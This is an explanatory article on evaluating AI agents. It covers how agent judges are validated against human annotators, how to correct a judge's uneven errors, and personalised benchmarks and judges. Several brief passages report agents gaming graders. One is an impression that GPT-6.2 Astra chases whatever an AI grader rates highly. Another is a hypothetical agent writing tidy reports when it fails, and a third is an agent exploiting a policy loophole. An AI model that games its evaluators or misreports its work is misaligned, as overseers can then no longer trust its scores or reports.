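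At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher then leaves out one person, $j$, and treats the remaining people as the standard. On each example, either the model or person $j$ matches the others more closely, or they tie. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats person $j$ if a significance test supports

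$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for every person and corrects for the greater chance of a lucky win across many comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench, the set of paired chatbot answers. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with shape.

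A large allowance can let a useless judge pass. In the invented set of 100 trip-booking runs, 10 were successful. If three experts label every run correctly, the judge that marks every run as a failure without reading it matches them on 90 runs, so $\rho_j^f = 0.90$ and $\rho_j^h = 1$ for each expert. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the judge only has to score significantly above 0.80, which it does, so it beats all three experts and passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and anyone judging agents that mostly fail should use it.

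*AltRA-Test*, by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), would catch this judge. It also removes the need for the same people to label every example. For each example, it draws a small panel of human labels, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for more than two annotators. If $R_h$ is the alpha of the all-human panels and $R_m$ that of the mixed ones, the model passes when resampling the data gives 95% confidence that

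$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

At the default settings, the model may add at most 10% to the disagreement among the people. The three experts in the example never disagree, so the model may add none, but adding the judge to the panel lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. This rose to 95 when each model used the best of five kinds of prompt, though picking the best of five also makes passing by luck more likely. Both papers tested language-model judges, and an agent judge might do better when the material given to the judge lacks the decisive evidence. Even so, the first premise seems to need checking for each task. About 100 examples are often enough, so checking takes fairly little work.

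Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the people. Three people with different blind spots can correct one another, as the majority vote on DevAI did, but if one model marks everything, the same blind spot affects every verdict. So even if people also share mistakes with each other, and the model is as good as another person, which is all the premise requires, replacing the whole panel with it differs from replacing one member.

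### New tasks and stronger agents

The best evidence that agreement carries over to other tasks comes from AJ-Bench, where tools helped judges in three different domains. But success in both annotator tests depended heavily on the dataset, so passing on one task is weak evidence of passing on the next. Stronger agents are also more likely to solve a task in a way the judge has never seen, and You et al. warn that a judge limited to its own knowledge may penalise new but valid approaches. Strong agents may also be better at pleasing a judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra pursues whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

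Research proposals are hard to judge because nobody can run a program to find out which is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another expert.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in groups of three, each group answering one question about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each group from 1 to 5. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated the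 77% by comparing that researcher's preference in each pair with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

The human figure therefore applies to clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, which is an agreement score of about 0.06 after correcting for chance. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for a model to match. It seems that on ordinary proposals, a second expert would also have been a poor replacement for the first.

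Fable 5's 60% is also unreliable. A model that guessed on 92 pairs could easily score ten points above or below 50%. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored about 60%. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other 18 models scored clearly above chance.

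Some of the failures may be fixable. The researchers and the models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so this means about three more correct judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

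A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model could do their best, because the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model could not search the web. The schedule supports the first point, since it allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. With more time, the experts might have agreed more or changed their minds about which proposals were good, so a model that disagrees with their judgments isn't necessarily wrong.

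### When people cannot judge the work

Defenders of agent judges can go further and argue, as Zhu and colleagues do, that human judgment is becoming the wrong standard in some domains. If so, an agent's low agreement with human judges might count in its favour.

This has some merit. In many of the cases where a model passed AltRA-Test, putting it on the panel raised agreement, which suggests that it captured the shared judgement better than a typical person did. On TASTE, as on DevAI, a model loses points whenever it is right and the experts are wrong.

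The claim is too broad. AI models have not obviously overtaken people in everyday professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the group's standard for employees. People can also check a lot of work that they couldn't do themselves. Someone who couldn't write a database query can still see that a record lists a customer's address as 14 Mill Road when it should be 41.

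If people can't tell good work from bad, they can't tell a good agent judge from a bad one either, because they would have to know which of its verdicts were right. A second agent judge could check the first, but then someone would have to validate the second, and so on. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is right, since judges tend to fail on the same cases.

The regress stops when a verdict can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, such as whether an experiment succeeds, a proof passes a program's check of each step, or a refund arrives in the customer's account. A judge that predicts such outcomes well deserves some trust, even on cases where people would have disagreed with it. Extending that trust to cases without known outcomes still depends on the second premise, and the outcomes that matter most may take years to appear.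 Baig and colleagues expect that measuring models' ability in safety research will probably continue to need human data.

### Uneven errors

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to rank agents correctly, as long as it errs at the same rates on all of them. The best support for the third premise comes from the phone tasks, where the most accurate judge nearly reproduced the human ranking.

But a judge can be less accurate on one agent than on another without favouring either. Suppose agent A succeeds in 45% of its runs and agent B in 40%. The judge recognises both agents' successes equally well, but it more often mistakes B's failures for successes, perhaps because B writes a tidy report even when it fails.

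| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that truly succeed | 45% | 40% |
| Share of successes the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Share of failures the judge passes | 20% | 35% |
| Good runs passed, out of all runs | 40.5% | 36% |
| Bad runs passed, out of all runs | 11% | 21% |
| Measured success rate | 51.5% | 57% |

The worse agent scores 5.5 points higher. Running more tasks would narrow the margin of error around this wrong answer, which in one sense would make the problem worse.

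If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the true rate is recoverable. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of real failures that the judge fails. The observed pass rate mixes correct passes with false ones:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

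For A, the specificity is 0.80, so the true rate is $(0.515 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.315/0.70 = 45\%$. For B, the specificity is 0.65, so the true rate is $(0.57 + 0.65 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.65 - 1) = 0.22/0.55 = 40\%$.

The developer has to measure the error rates separately for each agent. Pooling the two agents' failures and using one specificity of about 0.72 for both would give 38% for A and 47% for B, which widens the false lead instead of removing it. Using an error rate from a published test of the judge is riskier still, because it was measured on other agents' work. The formula also becomes unstable as the judge's verdicts approach coin tosses, because the denominator approaches zero.

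### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Calderon and colleagues point to a line of statistical work on correcting estimates that rest on model labels. It includes prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge marks a large number of runs, $N$, and people mark a small random sample, $n$, which the judge marks as well. Write $J$ for the judge's verdict and $Y$ for the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The simplest version of the estimate is

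$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(Y_k - J_k\right)$$

The first part is the judge's pass rate over all the runs. The second is the average amount by which the judge was too harsh or too generous in the sample.

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 runs of each agent and people mark 200 of those runs for each. In a typical sample from A, the judge passes 103 runs and people pass 90, so the correction is −6.5 points and the estimate is 45%. In a typical sample from B, the judge passes 114 and people pass 80, so the correction is −17 points and the estimate is 40%. The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate or even-handed, but the sample must be random, and the method treats the human labels as correct.

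This removes the bias, but in the example it saves little human work. The 95% margin on the difference between the agents is about 8.6 points, compared with 9.7 if the team used only the human labels and none of the 20,000 machine verdicts. With the same labels, the formula that uses sensitivity and specificity would give a wider margin than either, about 13 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 620 human labels per agent with the judge and 750 without it.

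The more accurate the judge, the fewer human labels the comparison needs. If the judge erred on only 5% of each agent's runs, about 170 labels per agent would be enough. But even a good judge can't establish a small difference between agents without some human labels or other trusted outcomes. The uneven errors are therefore a much stronger objection to using a judge unchecked than to using one at all.

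### What else a human judge does

Someone filling in a leaderboard may well get only a verdict from a human judge. An agent judge can give a verdict and a written reason, which is more than many annotators give. The fourth premise is weaker when judges must also decide what should count as success.

Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know of relevant earlier work. An agent judge that reads carefully and searches the literature could help with both. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually settle those. But 21% arose because the researchers weighted or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability differently, which more evidence about the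 proposal wouldn't necessarily resolve.

The same distinction appears in simpler tasks. When Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, the database showed exactly what it had booked, but somebody still had to decide whether an airline's agent should use loopholes on a customer's behalf. Omar and colleagues write that in tasks with no independent right answer, "human judgment defines the correct label". A model can predict that judgement, perhaps very well, but its prediction is right only if it matches what people would decide.

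People can make such decisions in advance for the cases they foresee. They write the rubric, and the agent judge applies it thousands of times, as in the research tasks of Mind2Web 2. But nobody foresaw the airline's loophole, and an agent judge working from the written policy would have had to guess. People often find out what they want from a rule only when an awkward case comes up, so they need to keep seeing some cases after the rubric is finished.

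Someone also has to be responsible for the verdict. If a judge wrongly passes a refund task and the customer never gets the money, the customer may want an explanation, a reversal and perhaps compensation. An agent judge can explain its verdict, but it can't owe compensation or lose its job for carelessness. The company that uses it can take responsibility without having a person read every case, as companies already do for other automated decisions. To take that responsibility seriously, the company has to know how often the judge is wrong and have a way to reopen cases.

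### Dividing the work

People and agents can also share the judging. People can audit a random sample of the agent judge's verdicts, or make every decision themselves while an agent gathers the evidence. The costs below assume 10,000 runs and the rough ratio from DevAI, where the agent judge cost about a tenth as much as one person.

| | Full replacement | Human audit of a sample | AI assistance to a human judge |
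|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides each case | Agent judge | Agent judge | Person |
| Human verdicts | None | 200 | 10,000 |
| Cost, if one person marking everything costs 100 | 10 | 12 | 10, plus the person's time |
| Errors that favour one agent | Stay hidden | Show up in the average | A person may catch them case by case |
| A wrong verdict on one customer | Stands | Usually stands | A person may catch it |

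Replacing human judges entirely is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and soon become apparent. For example, a developer who compares two versions of an agent every night loses little if the judge picks the wrong one and a program's tests expose the fault the next day. Full replacement is hard to justify for a published ranking of closely matched agents.

An audit works well for rankings and other averages, and it is cheap at 2 points on top of 10. But it corrects only the success rate and leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In the example above, the team would learn that the judge passes 35% of B's failures, but not which of the thousands of unaudited runs it wrongly passed. When individual cases matter, the team also needs to let users appeal, or to have people review extra cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The team should keep those extra cases out of the random sample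 because they would distort the estimate.

Having an agent assist a human judge makes most sense where a single error is serious or the standard is still unsettled. The agent opens the files, runs the queries and lists what it found, and the person reaches a verdict from those findings. But a busy person may simply approve the agent's draft, in which case the agent has in effect replaced a judge who still has to be paid. Recording the person's verdict before showing them the agent's would guard against this and would also show how often the two differ.

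Discussion does not guarantee better judgement, even between people. In TASTE, agreement with outside researchers after discussion rose from 59% to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% for all judgements. Both changes could be due to chance. An assistant that supplies a missing fact is probably more useful than one that argues for a verdict.

An audit also goes out of date when the judge's model or instructions change, or when the agent changes. The 200 labels describe only one judge's errors on one agent's runs, so the team then needs a new sample.

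## What it means to evaluate an agent for a particular user

A judge, whether a person or an agent, has to know what counts as success, and that can depend on the user. For example, a judge who knows nothing about a traveller can't tell whether an agent responded correctly to "book my usual hotel". *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a process that lets the same task end differently for different users, and the paper gives each user a separate measure of success.

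### Four things to fit to the user

Researchers can fit four parts of an evaluation to a user:

- the tasks, such as the kinds of spreadsheet that a particular accountant works on
- the context, meaning the emails, purchases, files and stored memories that the agent can consult
- the criteria of success, since one traveller may want the cheapest train and another the one with the fewest changes
- the ranking, which puts agents in order of how well they serve this one person

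In symbols, the score of agent $A$ for user $u$ is

$$V_u(A) = \frac{1}{|Q_u|}\sum_{q \in Q_u} R_u\big(\tau_A(q, c_u)\big)$$

Here $Q_u$ is the set of tasks, $c_u$ is the context, $\tau_A(q, c_u)$ is the trajectory when agent $A$ attempts task $q$ in that context, and $R_u$ is the user's measure of success. A personal ranking orders the agents by $V_u(A)$. The values of $R_u$ can come from the user's own verdicts or from a model's predictions of them.

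A test can personalise one part and leave the others general. If a user asks how many air miles she has, the context is specific to her, but the criterion that the answer must match the account is the same for everyone.

### Adapting to users, or serving one of them

An agent that adapts well to users in general may not be the best choice for a given person. Suppose two agents score as follows for three users:

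| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Agent B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 65 |

Agent A has the higher average, but users 1 and 2 would be better off with agent B. If they relied on a benchmark that reports only the average, they would choose agent A.

An evaluation can also help a user choose an agent without measuring how well the agent adapts to her. Suppose an accountant gives two agents 30 of her own spreadsheet jobs, with every requirement written out. The results help her choose between them, but the agents had nothing to work out about her, so the better one might ignore her habits entirely.

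### iPrefBench: what to infer and what to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent carries out a request separately from whether it makes the right choices for the user. In the paper's example, a user asks for a new game controller. An agent that orders one has carried out the request, but the order is useless if the controller doesn't work with the user's console. Some criteria therefore cover the operation, such as buying a controller, and others cover each choice that depends on the user, such as the right model. An agent could also get everything right by asking the user about every detail, including which console they own when their purchase history already shows it, so *iPrefBench* scores the agent's questions as well.

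The benchmark has 130 tasks in 26 apps on a simulated iPhone. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, and the agent starts with a written log of 3,051 past events, such as orders, messages and workouts. Every request leaves out some details. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant Jordan usually visits, but only Jordan knows the time and the size of the party. The agent can put questions to a model that plays Jordan, but that model is instructed not to volunteer information.

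A task counts as a success only if the agent completes every operation and makes every choice correctly. The agent's questions have their own recall and precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed details the agent asked for}}{\text{all details only the user knows}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{needed details the agent asked for}}{\text{all requests for details}}$$

Asking for something that is in the log, is irrelevant or has already come up lowers precision.

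| Percentages | Tasks fully right | Operations | Choices the log settles | Choices only the user can settle | Question recall | Question precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
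| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The agents mostly managed the operations but made the wrong choices. In one task, Jordan wanted a round trip "for a few days coming up", and the agent accepted the dates that the app had filled in. Every agent got more of the user-only choices right than expected from its recall. The two columns use different averages, but the gap is large enough, especially for Kimi K3, to suggest that some of the right choices were lucky guesses. The researchers had tried to prevent this by picking answers that differed from the apps' defaults.

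Giving agents more information about the user didn't make them better at identifying what was still missing. When Qwen3.8-27B received the 50 most relevant events from the log, its score rose from 35% to 63% on choices that the log could settle. Giving it the full log didn't raise that score further, and its question recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more history.

Ning and colleagues also told two agents to list their questions before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details that only Jordan knew. By that count, the agent originally asked for 29 of them and made 19 needless requests. With the new instruction, it asked for 96 and made 130 needless requests, one per task.

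Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. Someone booking flights may gladly answer an extra question to avoid the wrong dates, while someone who wants a grocery order repeated may find it irritating. The success rate doesn't count needless questions, so the version that asks more questions is better by that measure. Reporting precision separately lets readers decide how much needless questions matter to them, and they could reasonably rank the two versions differently.

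Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the runs, and was also one of the seven agents. In a sample of 100 runs, its verdicts matched human ones on 95.7% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa 0.89), and a Gemini judge gave similar results. The more important limit is that Jordan is the only user in the evaluation. The scores are evidence of how well agents adapt to a user with a recorded history, but somebody with different habits can't use them to choose an agent.

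### Three other benchmarks

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills a desktop computer with the emails, bank records and browsing history of Michael Scott, the manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) introduced the user Jordan Avery and the phone apps that iPrefBench later reused. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests conversational assistants with many invented users instead of one.

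| | MyPCBench | iOSWorld | PersonaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | One fictional character's records in 17 web apps | One invented person's records in 26 phone apps | 1,500 profiles with real people's demographics but model-written preferences and histories |
| Tasks | 184, adapted from requests in an online community | 133, of which 46 need memory or personalisation | 111, from setting alarms to planning trips |
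| Scoring | A model marks each item of a rubric | A model passes or fails the whole run | A model marks completion, and personalisation from 1 to 4 |
| Main result | The best agent fully solved 55.4% of tasks | The best agent passed 52% of tasks | Assistants completed 89–96% of single-topic tasks but averaged only 1.9–2.3 for personalisation |

An agent may score low on a personal task for reasons that have little to do with the user. In iOSWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4 of the 46 memory and personalisation tasks when it worked from screenshots alone. It passed 25 when it also received a structured list of the buttons and text in each app and could open apps directly. Jordan's data and the questions were the same both times, so about half of the original failures seem to have come from trouble operating the phone. Ning and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving the agent the log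 and scoring operations separately.

In MyPCBench, too, agents often failed for ordinary reasons. The paper sorts 884 failures on rubric items by cause. The agent stopped too early in 354 of them, never opened an app it needed in 323, and made up facts about the user in only 31. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly inferred a habit, such as Michael's usual tip, in 9 of 11 tasks, well above its overall success rate. However, the paper has no category for agents that read the right records but drew the wrong conclusion about a preference, so such mistakes may be more common than the counts suggest.

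Another reason for the low personalisation scores in PersonaLens is that, in the main comparison, the assistants were told to personalise their answers but had no profile of the user, so they knew only what came up in conversation. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet summaries of the user's past interactions, its score rose from 2.13 to 2.59. Demographic details alone raised it only to 2.16. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison suggests that a user's past interactions are much more useful to an assistant than their age or nationality.

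The personalisation marks are also less trustworthy than the completion marks. The judge's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 on task completion but 0.52 on personalisation. Although PersonaLens has many users, its main results are averages over a sample of 50 profiles. Like the single-user benchmarks, it measures adaptation in general and doesn't produce a ranking for each person.

### Replaying one change for different users

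When two users get different results from the same agent, the cause could be their tasks, their data or chance. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding the event fixed and varying only what the agent has stored for each user.

In the main example, an online statistics service starts requiring agents to specify a method when they request a correlation. A light user's agent has stored nothing about the service, so it may see one error message, add the method and carry on. A power user's agent has stored the old rules, along with a procedure for writing reports that relies on them. It may fix the failed request and still produce broken reports the following week. If company policy on personal data has changed at the same time, an agent following the saved procedure may also put names into reports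 that should no longer contain them.

Qian and colleagues set four conditions for such a test. A specific change must occur during the test, and the agent must carry its stored state across the change. The researchers must measure effects on some other part of the system, such as saved procedures when a tool has changed. They must also repeat the same change with different users' stored states. To trace where failures spread, they would map in advance which memories, procedures and rules depend on the changed tool, and then rerun each user's old tasks. One of their five measures is the share of working tasks that the change breaks:

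$$\rho = \frac{\text{tasks that passed before and fail after}}{\text{tasks that passed before}}$$

The argument for the proposal relies partly on an audit of 15 existing benchmarks. Three met the first two conditions, and none met either of the other two. This is good evidence of a gap among those 15, though the researchers chose the sample and defined the conditions narrowly.

They have not shown that failures spread in this way. In a simulation, an agent that repaired its mistakes after an error recovered about equally fast for both users, yet the power user lost half of the tasks that had worked before and the light user lost none. But the researchers had specified how likely the agent was to repair each kind of fault and which procedures depended on the service, so the result illustrates what the measure could detect but provides little evidence about actual agents. They also ran 1,320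 steps with one real model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mainly to check that their software could read and score its actions. Neither exercise involved real users or compared competing agents.

A working version could still be useful. If one agent recovered fastest for light users but did the most damage for power users, neither group could learn that from a single score. But the results would apply to types of user, and a real person may not fit either type.

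### Preferences that should not apply

An agent can recall a user's preference correctly and still be wrong to use it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of people and often organises small reunions. The user writes that their cat has been moody and asks for ideas for a Valentine's Day gift for it. The reunions have nothing to do with the cat, but when the researchers gave a model the stored preference, words such as "reunion" and "lively" became much more likely in its answer. The answer shifted towards suggesting a party, which a moody cat would probably dislike.

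Feng and colleagues gave each pairing of a preference and a request one of three labels. "Ignore" means that the preference is irrelevant, "support" that it should appear alongside general suggestions, and "dominate" that it must determine the answer. People and four models then chose between the labels:

| Correct answers | People | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
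| Ignore | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Support | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Dominate | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

The models did this badly even though they were instructed to consider whether the preference was relevant. Earlier benchmarks could easily have failed to reveal the problem. As Feng and colleagues point out, they were usually designed on the assumption that a stored preference should determine the answer, so an assistant would not score lower for using every preference it had.

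In the table, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, did worst, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. That pattern does appear when the models write full replies. With a standard prompt, Qwen ignored the irrelevant preference 46% of the time, and the three larger models did so between 2% and 7% of the time. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

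A remedy that Feng and colleagues tested is to consider how the user would have phrased the request. Somebody who wanted a party for the cat would probably have mentioned a party. For each possible intention $i$, the method combines two judgements:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

Here $q$ is the request and $m$ is what the assistant remembers. The first factor is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they had that intention, and the second is how plausible the intention is for this user. In practice, a language model ranks the intentions on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on irrelevant preferences from 28% to 70%, while its accuracy on preferences that should determine the answer fell from 96% to 90%.

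iPrefBench covers some related cases with 2026 models. In 11 tasks the request contradicts an old habit, for example when a user who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. In another 10 the habit itself has changed. Jordan used to run in the mornings but had switched to cycling over the past month, and when Jordan asked to record "my usual morning workout", the agent started recording a run. The agents' personalisation scores were below their averages on both groups of tasks, although the groups are small.

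### Do invented users represent real people?

It makes sense to invent the user, because real bank records and messages are private and because researchers know the right answer when they have written it into the history themselves. But this also makes invented users more consistent than real people. When the evidence for one of Jordan's preferences was weak or mixed, Ning and colleagues' reviewers edited the history until it supported a clear preference. A real traveller may choose the window seat six times in ten, for reasons that don't appear in any log.

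PersonaLens has a different problem because a language model wrote its users' preferences. The model wrote them to suit each person's age, gender and background, using demographic data from a survey of 1,500 real people in 75 countries. Zhao and colleagues checked that the results were plausible, for instance that musical taste fitted age and culture. This check guards against implausible profiles, but it may also favour stereotypes. An assistant could then score well by guessing from demographics in a way that would annoy many real users. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the profiles may carry over the model's cultural and economic biases.

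The tasks in MyPCBench have a better claim to realism. The researchers went through 2,749 anonymised requests and uses from the community around OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, and rewrote suitable ones to fit Michael Scott's life. But people who join such a community are probably more interested in automation than most, and the researchers dropped requests that needed other apps. Michael Scott is also an odd stand-in for an ordinary user because he is a comic character, and models may know a lot about him from their training data.

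Invented users are most useful for finding failures. An agent that can't spot the edited, consistent habits of an invented user like Jordan Avery is unlikely to handle a real person's muddled ones. Success is weaker evidence, because in these benchmarks a right choice is one that matches the profile. Real users may want something their history doesn't suggest, or be unhappy with a choice that fits it perfectly, and an invented user can't report either problem.

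## Models that judge on a user's behalf

Users can say whether an agent chose well for them, but few would mark hundreds of test runs. A personalised judge is a model asked to predict how a particular person would judge a piece of work. Besides the work $x$ and its context $C$, it receives some information about the user, $h_u$, such as a description, past choices or stored memories:

$$\hat{y}_u = J(x, C, h_u)$$

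The reference labels for a personalised judge have to come from the user herself. When the DevAI experts disagreed about a program, they could debate until they settled on a verdict, and outsiders could check it. But if a traveller prefers the hotel with the longer walk, she isn't wrong, even if three experts would have chosen the other hotel. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls labelling by the user first-person evaluation, as opposed to third-person evaluation, where someone else judges from a description of the user. Tools also help a personalised judge less than an ordinary one, because an agent can look up how far the hotel is from the venue but may find no record of whether the traveller minds the walk.

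### Judging from a description

Dong and colleagues gave four models a persona, a question and two responses. The persona was a profile of a real person, with details such as education, location and religion. The models had to pick the response that the person had chosen or given, so guessing would be right half the time. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as high.

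GPT-4 did best on average:

| Data | What the judge had to predict | Agreement with the person | Agreement when certain | Share of cases with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text fits the author's traits | 94.6% | 94% | 46% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer the person preferred | 72.8% | 90% | 12% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 80% | 16% |
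| Empathic Conversations | The person's reaction to a news story | 59.1% | 4 of 4 cases | 1% |

The Reddit data inflates the judge's average, which is 72.5% with that data and 65% without it. In each Reddit pair, one text openly reflects the persona and the other doesn't, so the task is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a preference.

Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity", meaning that the profile often contains nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that somebody is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink. Using the model's stated certainty helped because GPT-4 could partly recognise such cases. The weaker GPT-3.5 could not, and its confident answers were hardly more accurate than the rest. Even with GPT-4, the improvement required setting aside more than four fifths of the cases on the three harder datasets.

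On PRISM, a judge could reach high agreement without using the profile, because one of the two answers was often better for almost anyone. GPT-4's overall agreement was about 72.7% whether it had the full profile or only the person's religion. On the survey questions, where neither answer is better in general, the full profile raised agreement from about 59% to 63%.

The researchers also gave people the judge's task. For each of 300 survey questions, three crowd-workers read the profile and predicted the answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. On the cases each was certain about, GPT-4 was right 79.2% of the time and the people 71.4%. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpassed people here, but these figures come from only 48 and 42 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The overall result is more informative. People and GPT-4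 did about equally badly with the same profiles, so the profiles are probably a large part of the problem.

### Stereotypes

A judge that has only a demographic description of a user must rely on what people in that group tend to prefer. Suppose 60% of older users like short answers. A judge that knows only a user's age does best by predicting that every older user wants a short answer. It will agree with older users 60% of the time, which is better than chance, but it will be wrong about the same 40% of people every time. If a developer uses its verdicts to improve an agent, those people will get an agent fitted to other people's preferences.

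More detail doesn't necessarily solve this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) concerns cases where adding attributes lowers a model's agreement with people, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) distinguishes the people such descriptions help from those they hurt. The wording may matter too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews prompts from 47 papers and finds that they differ in how they ask a model to take on a person's perspective and how they word the person's demographics.

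### Judging from earlier judgments

A person's own past judgments avoid some of these problems because they show what that person chose. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one reply or "neutral". Each annotator judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, 100 for harmlessness, or both sets, making 4,200 judgments in all. From each set of 100 judgments, the researchers used 40 as a source of examples for an AI judge and tested it on the other 60.

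The researchers also recorded mouse movements and scrolling, and had the annotators watch a replay of each session and explain their reasoning aloud. The judge had 64 versions, one for each combination of four models, four kinds of example and four numbers of examples.

| Agreement with the individual | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic judge, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
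| PersonaJudge, average of 64 versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Generic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| The same model with eight examples and spoken reasoning | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The best of the 64 versions gained 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points, but the average gains were only 2.8 and 1.4. With that many versions, luck probably explains part of the best one's lead. Spoken reasoning helped most, while mouse and scrolling data often made the judge worse.

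Most of the benefit came from the first four examples. On harmlessness, average agreement was 44.4% with one example, 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. The judge predicted whether the person had any preference and then which reply they preferred, using separate examples for each step, so "eight examples" can mean up to 16 judgments. Each judgment took about a minute and explaining it aloud took about five more, so the best version may take a person an hour and a half.

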